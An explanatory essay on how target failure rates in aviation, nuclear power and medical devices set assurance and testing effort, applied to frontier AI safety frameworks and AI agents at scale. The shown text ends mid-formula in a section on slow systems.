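# How target failure rates determine the assurance effort AI systems need

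## Failure rates, targets and assurance effort

Industries that build dangerous machines commonly work to a target failure rate, which is the highest rate of failure that a regulator, a developer or a society will accept for a given harm. Engineers must build a system that meets the target and give other people good reason to believe that it does. Engineers use the word "assurance" for both this justified confidence and the work that produces it. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long done both jobs, and some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to borrow their methods.

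If the accepted failure rate falls from one in a thousand to one in a billion, the system has to fail a million times less often. Nobody can pay for a million times as much testing, so some of the extra work must be of a different kind. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, argue this from long experience with critical systems such as flight control. They write that methods that work for everyday software do not scale up to rates like 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per hour, which lie outside any individual's experience.

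### Hazards, failures and rates

A hazard is a state of a system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. One example is an aircraft pitching down without a command from the pilot. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of a language model whose biased output harms particular groups.

A failure is an event, the moment when something stops performing a required function. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* gives the example of a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds. The valve fails when its closing time exceeds that limit, so a valve that takes 14 seconds may be sluggish but has not failed. Failures can be counted only if the requirement has been stated.

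For AI systems, the requirement is often missing. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is meaningful only when it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the intended users, inputs and conditions, and documented evidence. Under their own strict definition, a correct answer that rests on unsound reasoning is a failure, while a system succeeds if it notices a gap in its reasoning and refers the question to a person. A developer who scores only final answers would get a different failure rate from the same logs.

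The failure rate is how often a system fails in a specified way, per hour or per use. For systems that sit idle until something else goes wrong, engineers prefer the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails when it is called on once. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives an example of each. Flight control, which runs continuously, may have to meet 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour. The software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to meet 10⁻³ per demand. These targets are closer than they look, because if a plant needs its protection system once a year, 10⁻³ per demand comes to one unprotected emergency in a thousand years, or about 10⁻⁷ per hour.

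The aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is less extreme than it sounds. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. They also suggest that a rate per flight might be more sensible than a rate per hour, because safety-related failures are most likely at take-off and landing.

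### From a mission to a single input

Targets usually concern an hour, a flight or a year, while software handles one input at a time. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, two researchers at NASA, connect the two in a few lines. Let p be the chance that a program fails on any one input. If p stays the same throughout and each input is an independent trial, the program gets through n inputs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With K inputs per hour over t hours, n equals Kt. For small p and large n, an exponential closely approximates the chance P of at least one failure:

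P = 1 − exp(−Kpt)

Solving the formula for p gives p = −ln(1 − P)/(Kt), the highest p that a target of P permits. When P is tiny, this is very nearly the target divided by the number of inputs.

The worked example uses the input rate of a digital flight-control system, which is 10 inputs a second. The target is a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a 10-hour mission. The system receives 360,000 inputs in that time, so the probability of failure per input, p, can be no more than 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, or one failure in about 360 trillion inputs. A slower system can meet its target with a higher p. At one input a minute, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour allows a p of 1.67 × 10⁻¹¹, because the system receives only 60 inputs an hour.

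A system with a very low failure rate per use can still fail repeatedly under heavy use. If a language-model service answered a million requests an hour, with a one-in-a-billion chance each time of producing a particular harmful answer, it would produce that answer about nine times a year.

The formula assumes that p is constant. Butler and Finelli warn that if p changes during a mission, the analyst has to estimate p as a function of time, which requires even more testing. The assumption fits poorly for AI agents that keep a memory between tasks, because their later behavior depends on what they have stored.

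### Why a deterministic program has a failure rate

Hardware can fail because it wears out, breaks, or suffers from radiation or electrical interference. Engineers call these random hardware failures and can measure how often they occur in a batch of identical parts. Software, which does not wear out, fails because of systematic faults, which are mistakes in design or specification. The entry *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines such a failure as one linked deterministically to a cause that can be removed only by changing something such as the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures.

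A program can have a failure rate even though it does the same thing every time it gets the same input in the same internal state. Littlewood argues that the uncertainty comes from the surroundings that supply the inputs. Some subset of the possible inputs triggers the fault, and nobody knows when the next one will arrive, so a probability is a natural way to describe when the program will next fail. The wait can be very long. Littlewood cites fault data from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each show up roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Language models add another source of chance because they usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can go well once and badly the next time.

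A failure rate depends on the operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions that a system meets in real use. The same operating system can run well at one site and badly at another. Test results predict reliability in real use only if testers choose cases in the same proportions as they will occur there, and Littlewood knew of no way to test a program under one profile and calculate its reliability under another. This makes it hard to estimate a public chatbot's failure rate from tests, because users can type anything and some are looking for inputs that make it fail.

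Khlaaf argues that hardware techniques based on how often parts break cannot work for software and AI, whose failures are systematic, and that they distract from the design errors that cause the harm. This seems right about finding faults, since an engineer cannot tell from a failure rate what to fix. But it does not refute Littlewood's argument, because he counts failures of the whole product in use and assumes nothing about worn parts. In practice, even hardware failure rates can mix random and systematic failures. Lundteigen and Rausand note that the rates manufacturers report mainly cover random failures, and that the rates users experience are often higher, partly because they include systematic failures.

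### Safety in a setting

A component can meet its requirements and still contribute to an accident. The software of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface because sensor noise from the unfolding legs registered as a touchdown. The software requirements did not mention this noise. In another accident, an airliner landed on a very wet runway and its wheels slid over the water instead of spinning up. The software that blocks the thrust reversers in flight did not detect the landing, so the pilots could not use them, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to hazard analysis, discusses both accidents. No component failed in either, so a count of component failures would not include them.

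Safety is therefore a property of a system in its setting. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aeroplane. Khlaaf similarly criticises AI developers, who tend to treat a system as safe when it does what they intended. A self-driving car that takes the correct lane before every turn does what it was intended to do, but it could still violate a safety requirement each time, because safety requirements limit what the car may do to other road users. In Khlaaf's example, the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

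### The claim and the confidence in it

An assurance case, also known as a safety case, is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby want it to include both a claim about the system and a judgment of how strongly the evidence supports that claim. For example, a case might claim with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in a billion hours (a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour). The 95% means that its makers expect one in twenty such judgments to be wrong.

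Littlewood and Strigini (2011), reviewing two decades of debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that the same evidence justifies less confidence in a stronger claim. At Sizewell B, for example, the original requirement for the shutdown software was a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per demand. According to Littlewood, the experts agreed that the evidence supported only 10⁻³, and a new review of the safety case for the whole plant found that 10⁻³ was sufficient. The experts were judging what claim the evidence could justify, and the true failure rate may have been lower than either figure.

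Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that intensive and expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are very improbable are often wrong, though he does not attribute the errors to wickedness. For example, Leveson and Thomas report that the maker of one aircraft's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

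Safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, generally make a yes-or-no claim, such as that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes attaching a probability to such a claim, partly so that a developer can tell which doubts matter most and when it has done enough. A lower target failure rate then requires more assurance work, and so does higher confidence in the same rate.

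### What the work consists of

Engineers can test every possible state of a simple device. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) accepts that for complex, integrated systems this may be impossible, because the states can't all be determined, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. In those cases, the guidance allows applicants to rely on planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. How rigorous that work must be depends on how severe the effects of a malfunction could be.

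Assurance effort has these parts:

- design, including backup systems and guards (simpler components that check another component's behaviour and block what is unsafe)
- analysis of hazards and their causes
- testing and, where feasible, mathematical proof
- review by people independent of the developers
- certification by a regulator or other outside body
- monitoring in service

Monitoring matters more for AI than for most machines. Pan and colleagues warn that when a developer changes a model, a prompt or a connected tool, the earlier evidence may no longer be valid, and someone has to retest whatever the change affects.

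Bloomfield and Rushby divide the work on a critical system into eight steps, in order. Engineers (1) describe the environment, which for an autopilot includes the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and the crew. They (2) state what the system must do in that environment and (3) examine the two together for hazards. They (4) write safety requirements, including acceptable failure rates, and (5) check that these requirements remove or reduce every hazard. If a remedy introduces a new hazard, as a fire-suppression system can, they return to the earlier steps. They then (6) specify how the system will work, (7) build it and verify that the specification and the product satisfy the safety requirements, and (8) assemble the assurance case that someone will use to decide whether the system may operate.

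Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, although the aviation industry relies mainly on code review, static analysis (automated inspection of the code) and testing. They trace all the failures to step 5, and often to earlier steps. For example, the developers of the MCAS flight-control software, which was involved in fatal Boeing 737 crashes, had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. If they are right, most of the remaining danger lies in hazards that the requirements never covered, and more testing against those requirements would not uncover them. AI is in a worse position than aviation on both the early and the late steps. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know where customers will use it, which undermines steps 1 to 5, and nobody understands in detail how a learned model produces its behaviour,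 which undermines steps 6 and 7.

Engineers can turn a target failure rate into an amount of assurance work in three ways. First, they can test until the results demonstrate the rate directly, but in Butler and Finelli's ten-hour case this would take more than a million years with a single copy. Second, they can prescribe work by level, so that a component whose failure could kill gets more analysis, testing and review than one whose failure would only cause annoyance. Littlewood agrees that good practice is necessary for very low failure rates but finds no evidence that it is sufficient. Third, they can divide the target among several components. If three components each fail on one demand in a thousand and their failures are independent, all three will fail on the same demand only once in a billion demands. But in the experiments Littlewood cites, separately written versions of a program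 did not fail independently.

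## How target failure rates are set

The best-known target failure rate is aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure, and it is partly a guess. Nuclear regulators start from a person's yearly risk of death, and medical-device makers write their own criteria. Frontier AI developers mostly describe what they want to prevent without giving a rate.

### Aviation's one in a billion

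The FAA traces the number to the British certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s, and to the British airworthiness rules that followed. The reasoning went like this:

1. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. Problems in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents, which makes 10⁻⁷ per hour.
3. A new design should do no worse, so all its catastrophic system failures together should occur less than once in 10 million hours.
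4. A design has about 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic. An equal share of the total for each one is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in it. One example is the loss of every cockpit display while the pilots are flying on instruments.

Only step 1 came from accident records, and the records allow other starting points. *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, from all causes. A tenth of that is four per 10 million hours, so a limit of one per 10 million requires new aircraft to be four times safer than the old ones, whereas in the official account it only requires them to be no worse.

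Step 2 was a rough estimate, step 3 was a judgment about what is reasonable, and step 4 was an assumption. The Joint Aviation Authorities, whose European guidance closely resembled the FAA's, wrote that they assumed the figure of 100 "arbitrarily".

Regulators gave each catastrophic failure condition a fixed share of 10⁻⁹ per hour so that each team of engineers could check its own system. A single limit for the whole aircraft can't be checked until someone has analysed every system numerically and added up the results. But the shares add up to 10⁻⁷ only if the guess of 100 catastrophic failure conditions is right. A design with 1,000 of them, all at the limit, would reach 10⁻⁶ per hour, which was the rate for serious accidents of every kind when the exercise began. Even 100 conditions at the limit would carry a substantial risk across a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini's fleet of 1,000 aircraft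 had a one in ten chance of suffering one particular failure in 30 years. With 100 such failures possible, it could expect about ten catastrophes in that time.

Less severe failures may happen more often. The FAA uses five classes:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some physical discomfort | About 10⁻³ |
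| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people badly hurt or killed | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

The FAA treats the 10⁻⁹ limit for catastrophic conditions as approximate. It may accept a calculated probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹, because it considers a factor of three still "on the order of" the limit.

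Besides meeting the calculated target, a design must ensure that no single failure, however improbable, can lead to a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions. A calculated value of 10⁻⁹ also counts for little if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA says that the values are not its goals for accident rates, and that it has kept them since Concorde because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable. That record is good evidence for the method as a whole, including the single-failure rule, but only weak evidence that 10⁻⁹ was the right number.

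The Joint Aviation Authorities wrote that their numerical methods did not apply directly to software, because nobody can feasibly assess the number and kinds of errors that remain in a finished program. They referred developers to a separate standard, which prescribes more work for more critical software. The same limit on numerical methods would apply to AI systems, since they are software.

### Nuclear risk to a person

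Britain's nuclear limits are based on the harm to a person. They go back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, after which Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE (1992) is the revised version.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates the industry, uses the same framework in its draft new edition of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). It treats a risk of death above 10⁻⁴ a year (one in 10,000) as unacceptable for a member of the public, and a risk below 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) as broadly acceptable. Those figures cover one person's risk from all sources. For workers, the upper figure is 10⁻³. For radiation from accidents alone, ONR applies 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ to anybody, on or off the site. It calls risks between the two levels tolerable rather than acceptable,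 because people live with them for some benefit and expect someone to keep reducing them.

The UK limits apply to a person's yearly chance of dying. To turn them into a failure rate, an analyst has to estimate how likely an accident is to kill that person, which depends on the weather, where the person is and what protective action follows. For example, if a particular release of radioactivity would kill the most exposed neighbour one time in a hundred, and no other accident added to the neighbour's risk, a yearly risk of 10⁻⁶ would allow one such release in 10,000 years. If the plant needed its protection system once a year, and every failure of that system led to the release, the system could fail on no more than one demand in 10,000.

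ONR has separate levels for large accidents. The combined frequency of all accidents at a site that would kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually, is unacceptable above 10⁻⁵ a year, and ONR gives it less attention below 10⁻⁷. ONR also sets levels according to the radiation dose that someone off the site would receive, much as aviation sets them by severity class. Accidents that give somebody 0.1 to 1 millisievert become unacceptable above one a year, and those that give more than 1,000 millisieverts above one in 10,000 years. These off-site levels apply to the total for a facility, so ONR does not need to guess how many kinds of accident there are, but they require the plant-wide analysis that the aviation authorities wanted to avoid.

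British law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, even after they meet their numerical targets. As ONR applies this duty, an operator must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Below 10⁻⁶, inspectors generally stop asking for improvements, but the duty remains. An operator therefore cannot work out its assurance effort from the target alone, because it must also show that further improvement is not reasonably practicable.

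The numbers for accidents have no such legal force. According to ONR, they came from arguments at public inquiries and from government policy statements. A site that exceeds the upper level may keep running if the operator shows that it has no practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term. For some stores of nuclear material there is no alternative, because shutting them down would not remove the hazard.

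ONR (2026) has proposed calling the numbers "risk indicators" instead of "numerical targets". The final text should appear in December 2026, according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

The legal duty may change. Britain's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce wants to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the risk, according to a passage quoted in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, by the law firm Burges Salmon. The taskforce also wants the government, instead of individual regulators, to define the national standard for tolerable risk, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The Prime Minister accepted all the recommendations in principle and promised to carry them out within two years, according to Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the future*.

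Countries set different targets for how often a nuclear plant may suffer core damage. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) lists targets of 10⁻⁴ a year for the United States and Japan, and 10⁻⁵ for France, Russia, Finland and Canada. The American figures are based on a policy that a plant should add less than 0.1% to people's background risk of death. Analysts converted this limit into absolute numbers using data from the 1980s, and according to Zamalloa-Chion, nobody has updated the baseline since.

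### Medical devices: the maker sets the criteria

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO 14971 as the risk-management standard for medical devices. The standard requires each manufacturer to decide what risks it will accept, and does not specify an acceptable failure rate. Senior managers must write a policy for setting the criteria for acceptable risk, taking into account regulations, the state of the art and the known concerns of stakeholders. The manufacturer then puts the criteria in a plan and judges each risk against them, usually by combining the severity of a harm with its probability.

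This suits an industry whose products range from thermometers to implanted defibrillators. A patient with a failing heart may reasonably accept a risk from a defibrillator that would be unacceptable in a thermometer. If a risk exceeds the criteria and the manufacturer cannot practicably reduce it further, the standard lets the manufacturer argue that the medical benefit outweighs the risk. The standard also requires criteria for harms whose probability nobody can estimate. For these, the manufacturer lists the possible consequences and judges the risk by them.

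The company that profits from the device also sets its target failure rate, which gives it a reason to choose a lenient one. As a safeguard, regulators and outside auditors can ask to see the company's written justification for the target.

### What frontier AI developers use

Frontier AI developers also set their own criteria. After an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. The leading frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which describe things a model could do that would call for stronger safeguards. Meta, for example, describes a model that could break into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help. OpenAI has a threshold for speeding up AI research. A model reaches it by making one model generation's worth of progress possible in a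 fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

The numbers in OpenAI's threshold measure the pace of research. A capability threshold defines when a developer should add safeguards, but it doesn't set how often harm may still happen once they are in place.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), written for SaferAI, graded all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

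None of the twelve companies stated its tolerance as both a severity and a probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't say what probability of it the company would accept. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. ONR also uses a threshold of 100 deaths, but specifies a frequency for it. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm".

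Companies had not set meaningful numerical targets for their safeguards either. Stelling and colleagues suggest that a developer could promise, for example, that fewer than 1% of attempts to trick a model into giving a forbidden answer will succeed. No company had promised anything comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic also reserved the right to consider competitors' conduct, so they could lower the level of safety they require if a rival released a dangerous model first.

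The overall percentages deserve some caution. The team graded what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. One team member, Siméon Campos, had helped devise the scheme behind the criteria, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. But the absence of a probability does not depend on how the team graded the companies.

### Should AI have a number?

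In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) contrast capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is too much. A risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because people care about capabilities only for the harm that could follow, but they think current risk estimates are too unreliable to decide releases. They therefore advise using risk thresholds to choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for release decisions.

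Stelling and colleagues also argue that, by choosing its safeguards, a developer has already accepted the remaining risk, whether or not it has quantified it. Publishing the figure makes the developer more accountable, because others can dispute it and see when the developer weakens it. This has some legal importance in California, where a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, because it is hard to prove that a company has broken a vaguer promise to keep risk "acceptable".

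Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that no major set of AI rules, including the European Union's AI Act, defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. They propose that a public authority, rather than the developer, set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it applies. Engineers would then use a statistical tool to check whether the system stays within the limit. Levy and Perl object that current assessments mix up the value judgment about how much risk to accept with the measurement of whether a system meets that limit. Because the probability and the input range would be public, anyone could repeat the test to confirm or overturn the original certificate.

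The separation seems right to me in principle for systems whose inputs an authority can describe, such as automatic emergency braking, which is Levy and Perl's case study. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose agent, because no authority can list what people will ask it to do. Levy and Perl also cite aviation's 10⁻⁹ as proof that complex systems can have verifiable numerical limits. That overstates the precedent, since the aviation authorities did not apply their numerical method directly to software.

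The main argument against requiring numbers is that people will invent them. Zamalloa-Chion collected safety targets from many industries and wants far more caution about AI, but does not want regulators to ask for "fake low probabilities" or AI companies to supply clever arguments for them. Ziosi and colleagues describe a field that changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus. A company in that field that has to report a chance of catastrophe below one in a million will probably do so even if the evidence doesn't support it.

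Regulators in established industries allow for risks that are hard to quantify. The FAA exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from its probability rules because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the probabilities. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. ONR lets inspectors focus on the hazard itself when knowledge of the risk is uncertain.

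These objections apply to treating an estimate as proof. A limit on acceptable harm can still be useful before anyone can show that a system meets it, because it shows how much evidence is missing. Koessler and colleagues' compromise therefore makes sense, as long as the developer publishes the limit and admits how weak the estimates are.

### How scale tightens a target

Suppose an AI agent carries out 10 million tasks a day, or 3.65 billion a year, and its developer will accept at most one severe failure a year, such as permanently wiping a company's records. The agent can then fail severely on at most one task in 3.65 billion, which gives a target failure rate of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per task.

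In a trial with 1,000 tasks a day, the same limit of one failure a year would allow a failure rate of 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, or one failure in 365,000 tasks. When the service grows to 10 million tasks a day, the target becomes 10,000 times stricter, although the agent and the harm are the same. If usage then grows tenfold, the target drops to 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹, and an agent that met the previous target may not meet the new one.

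Aviation's limit applies to each flight hour, so it stays at 10⁻⁹ however many aircraft are flying, and the expected number of accidents rises with traffic. The limit therefore protects individual passengers, whereas a limit per year would protect society as a whole. An AI developer that promises only a failure rate per task likewise accepts more harm as it gains customers.

The agent's target of one wiped database a year is about as strict as aviation's. If each task takes six minutes, the agent works a million hours a day, so its target is 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. That is within the factor of three that the FAA may allow on its limit for a catastrophic failure.

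One failure a year is also an average. If failures are independent, an agent with a severe failure rate of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per task has a 63% chance of at least one severe failure in a given year. A developer that wanted a 95% chance of no severe failures in a year would need a rate about 20 times lower, 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per task.

For worse harms, one a year would be far too many. ONR's upper level for accidents that kill 100 or more people is 10⁻⁵ a year. If the developer adopted that level, the agent could cause such an accident on at most 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its tasks. That is almost the same as the failure probability per input that Butler and Finelli calculated for flight control.

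## How many tests a target demands

The most direct way to show that a system meets its target is to run it many times and count the failures. Suppose a regulator accepts a failure probability of at most p per use, and a tester runs the system n times without a failure. A system with a failure probability of exactly p would pass all n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and a worse system would be less likely to. If (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 5%, a system that misses the target has at most a 5% chance of passing. Statisticians then say the test supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that the system meets its target.

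For any confidence level 1 − α, the tester needs (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of tests:

n ≥ ln(1/α) / −ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/α) / p

The approximation is very close when p is small. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3 and that of 100 is about 4.6, so n is about 3/p at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%. To support a failure probability below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 failure-free tests at 95% confidence or 4,600 at 99%. Raising the confidence level adds fewer tests than lowering the target failure rate. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence takes 2.3 times as many tests, while a target ten times stricter takes ten times as many.

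*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence in a limit means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of meeting its target. To calculate that probability, an assessor must also state how likely the system was to be good before the test, as Bayesian methods do.

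### Tests for each safety level

IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a limit on how often a safety function may fail. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, worked out how much failure-free operation would support each limit:

| Level | Limit per demand | Failure-free demands (95% / 99%) | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours (95% / 99%) |
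|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 30 / 46 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 / 460,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 300 / 460 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million / 4.6 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 / 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million / 46 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 / 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million / 460 million |

Running enough test demands is manageable even at the highest level, but accumulating enough failure-free hours is much harder. One copy of a continuously running system would need to run for 34 years without a failure to support the lowest level at 95% confidence, and 34,000 years to support the highest. For software, the standard recommends development methods instead of requiring anyone to demonstrate these rates. Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases in which anyone had demonstrated the rate to an assessor's satisfaction, although they think it should be routine.

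### When a test ends in failure

A tester who sees a failure can still support the same claim, but only with a longer test. Now n must be large enough that a system at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of producing no more than one failure. That takes about 4.7/p tests instead of 3/p, an increase of 58%. Two failures raise the number to about 6.3/p, and three to about 7.8/p. For the highest level in the table, one failure raises the number of tests from 30,000 to about 47,000.

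The tester must decide beforehand how many failures to allow. A tester who plans for none but extends the test after seeing one gives the system a second chance to pass. A system exactly at the limit would pass this two-stage test about 7.6% of the time, so the confidence is only about 92%.

Engineers who find a failure usually want to fix its cause. The repaired program is a different program, so strictly the test count goes back to zero.

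A failure-free test also often rejects good systems. At 95% confidence, a system whose failure rate equals the target has only a 5% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, its failure rate must be about 28 times lower than the target. A developer who can't make the system that reliable needs a longer test that tolerates some failures.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation is valid only if the tests are independent, the inputs match the operational profile, the tester recognises every failure, and the system stays the same. Developers often overlook these conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 application and has logs of about 100 million hours without a relevant failure. This exceeds the 30 million or 46 million hours the table requires, so the evidence looks sufficient.

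Ladkin and Littlewood reject it, mainly because an operating system carries information forward from one moment to the next, so its hours of operation are not independent trials. A single trial runs from start-up to shut-down and includes every input in between, with its timing. Such a long sequence will almost never recur, so the logs contain a small and scattered sample of the possible sequences. Even trials separated by a restart may not be independent, because the Linux kernel deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared to help generate random numbers.

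A nuclear protection system fits the assumption better because it can return to the same initial state after each demand. A chatbot that begins every conversation with a blank memory is similar, while an agent that keeps notes between tasks is more like the operating system. Test inputs can also be too similar. If a developer writes 50 prompts and has a program produce 200 variations of each, the 10,000 results may contain little more information than 50 independent tests.

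An operational profile that omits even one input can invalidate a test. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The operating records that a supplier gives a customer will usually leave this mode out. If the customer's equipment occasionally produces the same combination, the software will occasionally fail, however good its record. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

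Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the inputs in the record and in future use must have identical distributions. This is stricter than the mathematics requires. If no input is more than twice as common in use as it was in the tests, the failure probability in use is at most twice what it was in the tests. But the tests don't limit the failure probability on inputs they never included, and users of a public AI system will supply many of those.

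If a checker catches only a fraction d of the failures, n tests with no recorded failure support an upper limit of 3/(dn) on the failure rate, instead of 3/n. A checker that misses half the failures therefore doubles the number of tests needed. If it can't recognise one kind of failure, no amount of testing with that checker can show how often that kind occurs.

The last assumption, that the system does not change, rarely holds for AI. Zhao and colleagues note that developers of self-driving cars update the software while road tests continue and move the cars to new places. They suggest that the failure rate could still be treated as constant if a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, determines most of it and stays the same while the learned software changes. They treat this only as a first approximation, because new software can fail in ways that the subsystem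 handles less well.

### A million years of testing

Butler and Finelli worked out what direct testing would mean for their ten-hour flight-control mission. A system that just meets the 10⁻⁹ target fails once in 10¹⁰ hours on average. Testing several copies at once shortens the expected wait for a failure:

| Copies on test | Expected time until one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
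| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. Even these figures are too low, because a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. To be 95% confident that the system meets the target, a tester would have to run it for about three times as many hours without a failure, or 3.4 million years on one copy.

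### Extrapolating from repaired faults

Developers find and fix faults as they test, so a program's failure rate usually falls over time. Reliability-growth models use this history to predict the failure rate of the latest version, which nobody has yet tested for long. If developers could trust such a model at very low failure rates, they would need much less testing.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who had recorded how six programs improved as bugs were fixed. Program A1's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 at the first recorded stage to 0.00077 at the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures. On that line, each repair cuts the failure probability by about three quarters.

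The flight-control target allows a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. According to the fitted line, the program would reach this target after 23 repairs. Engineers must find the 23rd bug before they can repair it, and it causes a failure on only about one input in 107 trillion. At a tenth of a second per input, the expected wait is 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the expected wait for the last bug ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

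The calculation favors the method by assuming that the trend in the six measurements for A1, which cover about three powers of ten, continues for another eleven. Nothing in the data shows that it would. Butler and Finelli argue that testing would take too long even if it did.

Companies that test self-driving cars have similar records of disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues consider growth models useful for predicting disengagements and planning the test programme, but warn against basing safety decisions on the trend. Takeovers can become rarer because the car has improved, because it drives on easier roads, or because its drivers have learned to trust it.

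### Slow systems and fast tests

Butler and Finelli found one exception to their pessimism. Because a slow system can meet its target with a higher failure probability per input, it needs fewer tests. If each test is also short, a tester can work through many years' worth of use quickly. The expected test time until a failure is

D ≈ RKt/P

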